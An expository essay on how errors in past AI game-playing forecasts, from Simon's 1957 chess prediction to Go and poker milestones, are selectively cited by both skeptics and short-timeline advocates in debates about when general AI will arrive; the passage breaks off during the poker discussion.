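# Selective citation of game forecasting errors in debates about AI timelines

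## Game forecasts and the dispute over AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when general AI, or another very capable kind of AI, will arrive. General AI means AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, although forecasters' definitions vary. No such forecast has an agreed outcome yet, so people who argue about timelines look for older forecasts with known outcomes. Forecasts about games are useful for this because AI researchers have made them since the 1950s, and a match between a program and a champion has a date and a score.

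Two of these forecasts missed in opposite directions. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, told a meeting of operations researchers that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In a May 2014 *Wired* article, Rémi Coulom, designer of the Go program Crazy Stone, predicted that a computer would beat a top Go professional in about ten years, and one did so in less than two.

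People who doubt that general AI is close cite Simon. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, a page in an anonymous online catalogue of failed AI forecasts, lists his chess forecast with its ten-year interval. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) argues more carefully that Simon's error suggests experts excited by their field may understate its difficulties, but does not prove that optimism today is baseless. People who expect general AI soon cite Coulom or the widespread surprise over Go. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) wrote that his company, DeepMind, had reached the Go milestone "a decade earlier than many predicted."

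Selective citation means quoting the forecasting errors that help one's case and leaving out those that do not, whether or not on purpose. Either side can do this without misquoting anyone. Brundage made this complaint in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay written on the eve of DeepMind's most famous Go match. In Brundage's view, claims that a long wait was expected arguably rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls."

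### The game milestones

A game milestone is a dated event in which a program first beats the best human players at a game or meets some other stated standard. The events that people cite in this dispute do not all meet the same standard.

On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match. It relied on brute force. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, its 32 processors worked in parallel and evaluated 200 million positions a second. Kasparov had won an earlier match 4–2 in February 1996, although he lost the first game. IBM then improved the function that scores positions and hired more grandmasters as advisers. According to Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a world chess champion under regular time controls*, a program called Chess Genius had beaten Kasparov in 1994, but Deep Blue was the first to beat a world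 champion under regular time controls.

Brute force did not work for Go, which has a search space more than a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) times larger than that of chess, according to *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016). Their program, AlphaGo, reduced the search with two neural networks, which are systems that learn from data. The policy network picks out promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the others. The value network estimates the winner from a position, so the search doesn't always have to run to the end of the game. DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games by human experts, then improved it by having its networks play thousands of games against one another.

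AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, by five games to none behind closed doors in London on 5–9 October 2015. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whom Hassabis called the best player of the last decade, by four games to one in Seoul, deciding the match with its third win on 12 March. Beating Fan Hui and beating Lee Sedol are different standards, so anyone who scores a Go forecast has to say which match counts. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, near the bottom of a scale that runs to 9, and as Brundage points out, he won two of five informal games against AlphaGo at a faster pace.

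Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days. It finished ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Each night, a separate algorithm looked for weaknesses the professionals had exploited and repaired the three most important.

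Sandholm and Brown's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reported on 11 July 2019 that, among other tests, the program had come out ahead over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Pluribus computed a general plan by playing against copies of itself, then searched a limited number of moves ahead during each hand. It counts as a separate milestone because a program playing two-player poker can approximate a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, and so expect to at least break even, but this guarantee doesn't hold with more players.

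AlphaStar, another DeepMind program, is the last of the usual examples and a weaker one. It plays StarCraft II, a video game in which opponents command armies in real time, and it learned by imitating human games and then playing against other versions of itself. DeepMind (2019) reported on 30 October 2019 that AlphaStar had reached the Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* placed it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players on the European servers, or roughly the top 135, and described it as beating "all but the very best humans." Deep Blue, by contrast, beat the reigning world chess champion, so a list that includes both programs without noting this difference mixes two standards.

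### Measuring the errors

A forecast is too early if the predicted date falls before the milestone happened, and too late if it falls after. The terms "optimistic" and "pessimistic," which many writers use for these errors, fit badly here because some of the people who expect general AI soonest also dread it.

Waits differ greatly in length, so it helps to compare errors by division:

forecast ratio = the wait the forecaster expected / the wait that followed

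A ratio of 1 means the forecaster got the date right. A ratio below 1 means the predicted date was too early, and a ratio above 1 means it was too late.

Simon's forecast has an exact starting date. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, printed the address that Simon had given in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Rapaport and Simon (1998) later exchanged emails about where the forecast came from, and Simon named the same talk and article. Deep Blue's win came 39.5 years after the talk:

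10 / 39.5 ≈ 0.25

Simon said "within ten years," so the longest wait consistent with his forecast is ten years, about a quarter (0.25) of the actual wait.

For Coulom the *Wired* article supplies the starting date, which American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014) gives as 12 May 2014. AlphaGo clinched the match against Lee Sedol 22 months later, or 1.83 years:

10 / 1.83 ≈ 5.5

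Coulom expected a wait more than five times as long as the actual one. This figure is less firm than Simon's because the actual wait was so short that a few months change the ratio considerably. The article covered a tournament that takes place each March, and if Coulom spoke to the reporter there, the wait was about two years and the ratio about 5. If the Fan Hui match is the milestone, the wait from publication falls to 1.4 years and the ratio rises to about 7. Similar choices barely change Simon's ratio. Counting from the talk to Deep Blue's first single-game win over Kasparov, in February 1996, gives 0.26.

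Simon's forecast was off by a factor of about four and Coulom's by a factor of about five and a half, so the two errors are similar as ratios. They differ much more in years, with Simon missing by 29.5 and Coulom by about 8. A person who says "ten years" can be too late by ten years at most but too early by any number of years, so a comparison in years tends to make the too-early errors look worse. Ratios have no such ceiling, but they grow very large whenever a milestone follows soon after the forecast, even if the miss in years was small. For forecasts about general AI, where people disagree about whether the wait will be a few years or several decades, the ratio seems the better default, but a careful comparison would give both.

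Some forecasts don't specify a number of years, so no ratio can be calculated for them. Sandholm told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that when he took up poker research twelve years earlier he had not imagined a computer beating the best players, "at least not in my lifetime." He made a similar remark about six-player poker in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. Both wins came sooner than he had expected, but in each case he was recalling his expectation after his own program had won.

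### Why the argument turns to old forecasts

In 2026, forecasts of when general AI would arrive differed by decades, partly because forecasters were predicting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field early that year for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models did most of the drafting, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The report defines general AI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of the foremost AI companies, expected it within one to four years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates had shortened to about five years, counting from 2025, under published criteria for "weak" and "strong" versions, some of which require robotics. Prediction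 markets and models based on trends in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which requires the economy to adopt the machines after they are built.

So one survey produced two medians 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Definitions also vary. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked one group of researchers in 2019 when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They set a higher standard for another group, who had answered a survey in 2016, by asking when unaided machines would do every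 task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption.

The experts' answers have also changed. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2060 for their 90% standard, close to the 2058 they calculated from the 2016 survey for the stricter standard. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for the stricter standard moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Progress in AI over that year may well justify the change, but such a large shift in one year is also a reason to question how reliable the consensus is.

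Definitions do not explain the whole disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with the same employer, a similar education and the same evidence often disagree widely about timelines. In most fields, one could then check whose earlier forecasts had been right. Weather forecasters, for example, can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain. Forecasters of general AI cannot yet do this because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field has no resolved forecasts. A forecast is resolved when the event is judged to have happened or not, and nobody has yet been able to make a widely accepted judgment of this kind about general AI.

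Game forecasts offer a substitute. They were often made by leading AI researchers, and the events had rules, dates and winners. Deciding when a forecast came true still takes some judgment, as the two AlphaGo matches show, but the possible dates differ only by months. It is harder to say whether skill at forecasting games is good evidence of skill at forecasting general AI. Much of the work that general AI would have to do lacks the clear measure of success that a game has. A game also has fixed rules, and a small team can decide to put a great deal of computing power into it.

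People cite past errors in game forecasts to support three different views of AI timelines. Skeptics say the errors count against short timelines, because experts have mistaken early progress for a nearly finished job. Those who expect general AI soon say the errors count against long timelines, because experts have failed to foresee breakthroughs that were only a year or two away. Others say the errors are large and run in both directions, so they support only wide uncertainty. The forecasts by Simon and Coulom cannot settle the question, because they erred in opposite directions. A longer list of errors could, but only if its compiler selected forecasts without regard to whether they were too early or too late.

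## The skeptics' case from Simon's chess forecast

Simon's chess forecast was one of four he made in the 1957 talk, each with a limit of ten years. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, with whom he had written some of the first AI programs, so the forecasts belong to both men. The talk was mainly about heuristics, rules of thumb that often help to solve a problem but don't guarantee a solution. Simon told his audience that their field, operations research, had done well with problems that people could put into numbers and solve by a known method. Most of the important decisions executives faced were not like that, but he believed heuristics would let computers handle those too.

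### The four forecasts

Simon predicted that by 1967 a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition." By then, a computer would also have discovered and proved an important new mathematical theorem, and written music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs. He added, without giving a date, that machines would "in a visible future" handle the whole range of problems that people had applied their minds to.

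Conversable Economist reprints Simon's evidence. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, by Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. A computer was designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were still very few, but he thought the speed of progress justified the forecasts.

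Only the chess forecast has a clear outcome. Deep Blue's match against Kasparov was not for the title, and no computer has ever held it, so a scorer needs the proviso about the rules to count the forecast as fulfilled even in 1997. The proviso doesn't excuse the missed date, since in 1967 no program played well enough for the rules to make a difference.

The theorem forecast was in trouble two years before its deadline, according to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved geometry theorems, had written in 1960 that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised Gelernter's program for finding a new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, but Dreyfus traced the proof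 back to Pappus, around the year 300. Even the story that a program had found the proof was partly a rumor. According to Papert (1968) in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, researchers at a summer meeting in 1956 had found it by hand, using rules that Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, had proposed for a future program. People who retold the story later credited the proof to a program.

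Simon's forecasts about music and psychology are harder to score. He did not say which critics had to approve of the music. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and a competent judge had told him the results were aesthetically interesting, so a generous scorer might say that this forecast had half come true when he made it. It is hard to believe that most theories in psychology had become programs by 1967, but the forecast also allowed "qualitative statements" about programs, and that category is loose enough to argue over.

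Some of Simon's colleagues objected at once. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, the mathematician Richard Bellman mockingly advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) understood him to be calling their forecasts incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge.

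In an email exchange with Rapaport in September 1998, sixteen months after Deep Blue's win, Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology." He said that in the equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons, and added in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn." He referred Rapaport to the 1958 article for those reasons, but did not explain why chess had taken four times as long as he had forecast.

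Simon must have meant that the forecasts were right about what computers would eventually do. By that standard, the chess forecast succeeded, and anyone who concluded in 1967 that computers would never beat the champion was wrong. But debates about AI timelines are about dates, and his email gives no reason to think that his method would produce a more accurate date the second time.

### The argument in steps

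The skeptics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leading experts were confident that a difficult goal was about ten years away.
2. They had working programs to point to, and the programs were improving.
3. They could not see the part of the problem that would take the longest.
4. Today's experts also have impressive programs and expect a short wait, so they may be in the same position.

Simon and Newell were clearly experts. They shared the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. The early programs were also real achievements. In 1957 a theorem-proving program by Newell, Shaw and Simon proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work of logic. A program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner at chess in 1956 on a reduced six-by-six board, and by the following year another program was playing passable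 amateur games on a full board. Arthur Samuel's checkers program later beat a former Connecticut champion.

Checkers also shows what made chess so much harder. A program that looks ahead has to consider every legal move, every reply to each of those, and so on, so the number of lines multiplies at every stage. Papert gives about 7 legal moves as a plausible average for a checkers position and 30 for a chess position. For a program that looks six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, this means:

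checkers: 7^6 ≈ 118,000 lines

chess: 30^6 = 729,000,000 lines

The chess program has about 6,200 times as many lines to examine, although the average number of moves is only about four times as large. Newell, Shaw and Simon hoped that heuristics would spare the computer most of this work, because a human player seems to consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. Nobody found heuristics that good, but faster machines eventually overcame the difficulty. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it could examine 729 million in less than four seconds.

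Newell and Simon knew about the obstacle, so "could not see" is too strong. In 1955 Newell surveyed the problems of computer chess and concluded that the methods he was suggesting were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. Two years later he joined Simon in making a ten-year forecast. Early successes seem to have persuaded them that the obstacle would soon be overcome. This version of the argument is harder for today's experts to rebut, because showing that they know what the open problems are doesn't answer it.

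Applying the lesson of Simon's 1957 forecast to the present is still an argument by analogy. It gives a reason to discount expert confidence, but no way to tell by how much. To make a stronger case, a skeptic would have to name the obstacle that today's experts are underrating. Anyone can calculate the obstacle to lookahead search in chess, but people disagree about every obstacle proposed for general AI.

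### Dreyfus on chess programs

Dreyfus was the first to make this argument in detail. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation had recruited him to evaluate its AI program, which Newell and Simon headed, and it released his report over their objections. Dreyfus surveyed games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and reported that researchers repeatedly did well on simple tasks, announced that the rest would follow, and then got stuck.

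Translation was his clearest case. Programmers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and many of them felt that a working translation system was close. Ten years later, after the US government had spent about $16 million, programs still could not reliably use context to choose the right word. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many easy problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

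Bar-Hillel liked to collect failed forecasts. In 1959 he quoted one from 1957 that a machine would be able to read a whole page within about two years, then passed on an estimate he considered better, which was five years for a reliable print reader. Dreyfus, writing after the five years were up, noted that no versatile print reader was in sight. Bar-Hillel had studied over-optimism and corrected for it, but the estimate he preferred was still too early.

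Dreyfus drew a bolder conclusion from this record than most skeptics do today. He suspected that the early successes were not steps toward intelligence, and he compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress toward the moon. He argued that a good chess player first senses which part of the board matters and only then works through particular moves. A digital computer, he thought, could work through moves but could not sense where to look. It would therefore either have too many moves to search or use crude rules that sometimes discarded the winning one.

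Dreyfus was right about the programs he had examined. The one by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and no program was close to a championship in 1965. He was also right that researchers had not captured how chess masters choose their moves, but they never needed to. Humanist's *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* quotes Murray Campbell of IBM as saying there was "no psychology at work" in Deep Blue.

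Dreyfus was wrong about how much this mattered. He wrote in his report that "no chess program can play even amateur chess." In 1967 Papert, an AI researcher at MIT and a fierce critic of Dreyfus, arranged a game between him and MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost, and The New York Review of Books thought he admitted it "a trifle gracelessly." He protested that his sentence was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction. That is fair, but he had also placed chess among the activities in which significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort," a claim contradicted by Deep Blue, which was a digital computer.

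Dreyfus had conceded that a machine could in principle calculate chess to the end, so the obstacle he saw was a practical one, which depended on how fast the machines were. Papert complained in 1968 that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and never asked whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. That turned out to be the right question about chess. Dreyfus erred in the opposite direction from Simon, who had expected a few years of quick progress to continue. He took a few years of slow progress as a sign that a boundary was near. Since Dreyfus named no date, his error has no forecast ratio.

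Skeptics can use the pattern Dreyfus described, which has held up well, without accepting the barrier he inferred from it. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds AI safety research. He expected Dreyfus's report to be badly informed, but after reading it he judged its criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

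### The argument in use

Writers who cite early optimism draw on different statements, which are not equally good evidence. Conversable Economist's 2020 essay uses the chess forecast and the passage about the "visible future," but not Simon's other famous claim, from 1960, that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do." Dreyfus revived his attack in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), where he quoted the forecasts about chess, theorems and psychology, left out the one about music, and complained that the tenth anniversary of the talk had passed unnoticed.

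Simon's chess forecast has a date and a test, but it concerns only one game. His 1960 claim sounds like a forecast of general AI for 1980, which would make it much more relevant to AI timelines, but its meaning is uncertain. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to list the jobs people would keep, which involve handling rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser doubts that someone who expected human-level machines would have written this.

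His reading is reasonable, but I don't think the passage forces it.

Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which people specialize in what they do relatively well. The principle applies even when one party is better at everything, so people could keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. Skeptics who cite the 1960 claim should give this context, or instead cite his chess forecast, which was clearly wrong.

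Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists one failed forecast each from 23 named people, all with deadlines that had passed by 28 August 2026. The forecasts run from Alan Turing's in 1950, which looked fifty years ahead, to one in 2025 by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Three of the 23 concern chess. The headline finding is that every forecaster except Dreyfus "aimed too soon." This follows largely from the inclusion rule, since a forecast that misses its deadline was nearly always too early. Keenable does say that the list is a curated sample and not a census.

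Some skeptics make a narrower argument that doesn't use games as evidence about AI today. They grant that computers have often mastered games sooner than people expected, but point to driverless cars and factory robots, which failed to meet confident forecasts made in the 2010s. This argument doesn't depend entirely on a talk from 1957, but its evidence lacks the clear outcomes of game forecasts.

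### Was the early optimism typical?

Muehlhauser's review contains the main objection to the skeptics' case. He read several histories of AI and traced many published forecasts to their original sources. He found that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, that the field then became cautious, and that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype.

The best-known exaggeration comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article in which Minsky appears to promise a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also gets Turing's first name wrong. Dreyfus nevertheless used its forecasts in 1972 as an example of what experts were promising. Keenable's compilers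 still used a magazine quotation attributed to Minsky in 2026, although they note that he disputed it.

Not everyone in the field shared this optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future," if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, listened to the optimism of Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of AI, and asked whether he would live long enough to see it. The earliest survey Muehlhauser found on the question, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said longer. Muehlhauser adds that most early AI publications give no timeline, and that researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less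 reason to write about it.

This weakens the skeptics' first step. The record supports only the claim that some leading experts were confident, not that experts in general were. The comparison with today is also less direct because later researchers knew about the early failures. They had become wary by the mid-1970s, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did one specialized job for a business, rather than general AI. Even during that boom, senior researchers on a 1984 panel warned their colleagues against inflated expectations and coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared.

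Skeptics have a good answer to part of this. Even without the doubtful quotations, several forecasts by people who knew the field as well as anyone were badly wrong. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on the idea of machines that design better machines, guessed in 1962 that an explosive advance of this kind would come in 1978. More than 60 years after he wrote, it had not clearly happened, so his forecast ratio is at most about 0.25, close to Simon's for chess. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far beyond human intelligence to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Minsky wrote, in his own book rather than in a reporter's notes, that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation."

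The answer is limited because these men knew one another's work and shared many assumptions, so their errors count for less than the same number of independent ones. Shannon and Pierce were also well informed, and they were not fooled. Muehlhauser guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly with enthusiasts, he might have believed the early forecasts, but that with more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't know this, since he was reading fifty years later. If he is right, the lesson of the period is to also consult experts who aren't building the most exciting programs. That is useful advice, but it doesn't show that short timelines are wrong.

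Cautious forecasters also made errors. Drew McDermott, the AI researcher who moderated the 1984 panel, had criticized the field's excesses since the 1970s. McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that after Kasparov's win in 1996, he told his students computers would need many more years to challenge the best human players. Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following year.

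## The short-timelines case from Go and poker forecasts

Unlike Simon, McDermott underestimated progress in computer chess. People who expect general AI soon cite underestimates like his, mostly from Go, which AI researchers turned to after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

### What people expected of Go

The most extreme forecast appeared on 29 July 1997, eleven weeks after Deep Blue's win, in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," said Piet Hut, who thought it might even take longer. Hut was an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game, not a Go programmer. AlphaGo won its match against Lee Sedol 18.6 years after the article:

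100 / 18.6 ≈ 5.4

This is nearly the same as Coulom's ratio of 5.5, although Hut missed by about 81 years and Coulom by about eight.

The Go programmers in the article gave reasons but no dates. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest programs, called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless for Go." A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, and a Go player about 200. Even a program that could ignore most of them would need a year and a half to look fourteen moves ahead on a computer as fast as Deep Blue. It would also gain little from the search, because nobody had a simple formula for judging who was ahead. A chess program can start by adding up the value of the pieces, but in Go a single stone can turn a large territory over to the other side.

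This was a good diagnosis. AlphaGo's two networks picked out a few moves to consider and judged the resulting positions, the jobs that programmers in 1997 had found hardest. The paper was also right to doubt that anyone would win a $1.4 million prize for beating a human champion before the offer expired in 2000. But knowing what Go programs lacked was not enough to predict how long it would take to supply it.

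Coulom's forecast is better evidence than Hut's because Coulom wrote one of the leading Go programs. He told *Wired* "maybe ten years" for a win without a handicap (extra stones that the weaker player gets at the start), but added that he did not like to make predictions. People who cite the forecast usually leave out this caveat. The caveat doesn't change the ratio, but it makes Coulom a poor example of an overconfident expert.

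The third case is a show of hands at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of Alan Turing's centenary in June 2012, which about 33 winners of its Turing Award were due to attend. During a panel, the moderator asked when a computer would beat people at Go and turned first to Ken Thompson, the inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess. Thompson recalled a computer chess championship around 1980 where the participants had guessed when a program would beat the world champion. He said that everyone but him had been far too optimistic.

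The moderator then asked the room how long it would take, starting with long timelines and going down ten years at a time. People raised their hands at several points, including a fair number at ten years. When he asked who expected less than ten, only one man raised his hand, and the room laughed. The man said he thought it would be "solved in less than 10 years." AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a little over three years later and Lee Sedol within four.

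A viewer who found the recording years later complained that these luminaries had done worse than people guessing at random. Other viewers pointed out that the question was confusing, because "ten years" could mean about ten years from now or at some point within the next ten. A person who expected a win in eight years might have raised a hand at ten, then lowered it at "less than ten," thinking that the moderator now wanted much shorter waits. A hand at ninety years might have meant only that ninety was the limit. Many people never raised a hand, either because they expected an even longer wait or because they didn't want to guess in public. So nobody can work out the room's median forecast or forecast ratio from the recording. The audience probably did lean too late, and even some of the viewers who stressed the confusion accepted this.

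Thompson's warning may have contributed to this, since he was a respected figure and had just told the room that experts expect such things too soon. He was right that his colleagues' forecasts were too early, but his own forecast for chess, 2011, was 14 years too late. If that was his best guess and he made it in 1980, he expected to wait 31 years for something that took 17, a ratio of about 1.8.

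### From a missed date to a discount

People who expect general AI soon cite these cases as a reason to give less weight to the many experts who doubt that it is close. Well-informed people accurately described a barrier in Go and concluded that it would hold for a long time. A program broke it within a few years, using a method most of them had not been counting on. Today's experts can likewise describe the barriers they see to general AI.

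"Within a few years" fits the forecasts from 2012 and 2014, but not Hut's, which was proved wrong only after almost nineteen years. The point about the method is stronger. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026), who wrote his thesis on game-playing programs, recalls that researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate to be useful in games. Many master's students had tried them anyway and confirmed the prejudice. By 2013, graphics chips had become powerful enough for a simple network to learn Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Two years later, AlphaGo combined this kind of learning with search.

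The students' experiments were real evidence, and the researchers who trusted them were not careless. But a failed experiment shows only that a method doesn't work on the computers of the day. An expert who remembers the failure but forgets that qualification will predict success too late. This is a reason to discount expert doubt about general AI when it is based on what an approach could not do when last tried.

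Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues more broadly that when experts say a technology is fifty years away, they are mostly reporting that they don't see how to build it, and that they would feel the same way if it were two years away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky adds that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, while most experts judge from what they know themselves.

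Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when the technology really was decades away. If the forecast carries little information, it is a poor reason to expect a long wait, but it is no reason to expect a short one. Concluding that general AI is near still requires separate evidence, such as a measured trend or a convincing account of how little remains to be done.

### The missing decade

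Yudkowsky responded to DeepMind's AlphaGo announcement in January 2016, on the day it came out. He wrote that the result was a sign that general AI might be near, unlike Deep Blue or robotic cars. He also called it at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, an observation he credited to AlphaGo's designers.

His main reason for alarm, though, did not depend on whether anyone had forecast the match correctly. Go masters rely on intuition, which he took to be a product of the general way the human brain learns. If an artificial network could learn something similar, then human intelligence might be less complicated than people assumed, and current methods might already capture something fundamental about it. Brundage identified a different weakness in this argument a few weeks later. Researchers had found general approaches to building narrow systems, each good at one thing, which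 did not imply much progress toward building a general system.

The ten-year estimate spread further than this reasoning did. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, also from 2016, reported that earlier forecasts had put a computer's first win over any professional under regular tournament conditions "at least a decade away." Plaat writes in his textbook that Go "was thought to be safe from machine intelligence for at least another decade," and that experts in computer games, whom he does not name in this passage, had expected grandmaster play to be at least ten years off. The book's title page is dated October 2026, but its preface is dated April 2020, so the sentence may be several years older than the title page suggests.

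Coulom's forecast is the most obvious source for the claim, but it doesn't quite match. Coulom was one person, and he said "maybe" ten years, not "at least." His ten years also began in 2014, so by January 2016 he would have expected to wait about eight more. And he meant a win over a top professional, so he presumably expected a win over an ordinary one sooner. The claim may still be true, because other experts may well have expected a longer wait, but its appearance in three places doesn't show that there were three separate forecasts.

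### Brundage's objection

Brundage complained about cherry-picked polls because he knew of no rigorous survey of experts on the future of computer Go. He and others had said publicly, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. Some forecasts were much closer, including a 2011 extrapolation and a 2015 remark by Michael Bowling, who had essentially solved one form of two-player poker. Brundage thought the win was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported results, and he was not sure it was ahead at all after accounting for the resources DeepMind had used.

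Those resources were unusual. Individuals or very small groups had written most earlier Go programs, while DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. Brundage looked for rival programs that used more than about 36 ordinary processors and found none, although one from Facebook used 64 graphics chips. In DeepMind's own tests, adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage estimated that the version with one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and its rival Zen.

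So Coulom may have judged the pace of his field correctly but not foreseen that a large company would join it. According to Brundage, experts at a game AI gathering about a year before the match had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Many forecasters assume, without saying so, that people will go on working on a problem at about the present rate, and their forecasts can be wrong if someone then decides to spend a hundred times as much. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that a neglected problem will take a long time to solve, but a weaker reason to distrust a similar forecast for general AI, at least if the expert making it already expects companies to spend heavily.

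Brundage also made an inference from the hardware tests that supports the other side. If more computing power can take the same program from amateur to professional strength, the range of human ability at Go must be fairly narrow. He suggested that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, with better machines, a program could have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap. Experts would then have seen only a mediocre program shortly before the milestone.

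One objection to Brundage is that the win surprised specialists, which he concedes. He acknowledges that Coulom was knowledgeable about Go programs. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength." But Brundage argues that nobody should have trusted the specialists' intuitions, because research on forecasting had already found that simple models do better than gut feelings.

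This answer supports much of the short-timelines case, because if experts' intuitions about Go were worth little, their intuitions about general AI may be too. But people who argue for short timelines can't accept it and also claim that experts as a body expected Go to take another decade. They can still say that some leading specialists were badly wrong. Given Muehlhauser's history, skeptics who cite Simon can say about as much.

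### Odds on a poker match

Poker is the usual second example, and the evidence for it is different in kind. Just before Libratus played its match in January 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* reported that international betting sites considered the program a clear underdog, at between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against. Darrow (2017), in *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning*, gave the same odds after the first day's play, when Libratus was already ahead. Ignoring the bookmakers' margin, they correspond to these chances of a win:

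4 to 1 against: 1 / (4 + 1) = 20%

5 to 1 against: 1 / (5 + 1) ≈ 17%

The odds had a plausible basis. Four professionals had beaten Claudico, an earlier program from Carnegie Mellon, in 2015, and two of them were back to play Libratus. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) describes their win over Claudico as decisive. But a forecaster who had followed that match recalled in a comment on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open that the humans' lead had not been statistically significant, and that two of the four hadn't seemed to be trying. If so, the bettors may have read too much into that win.

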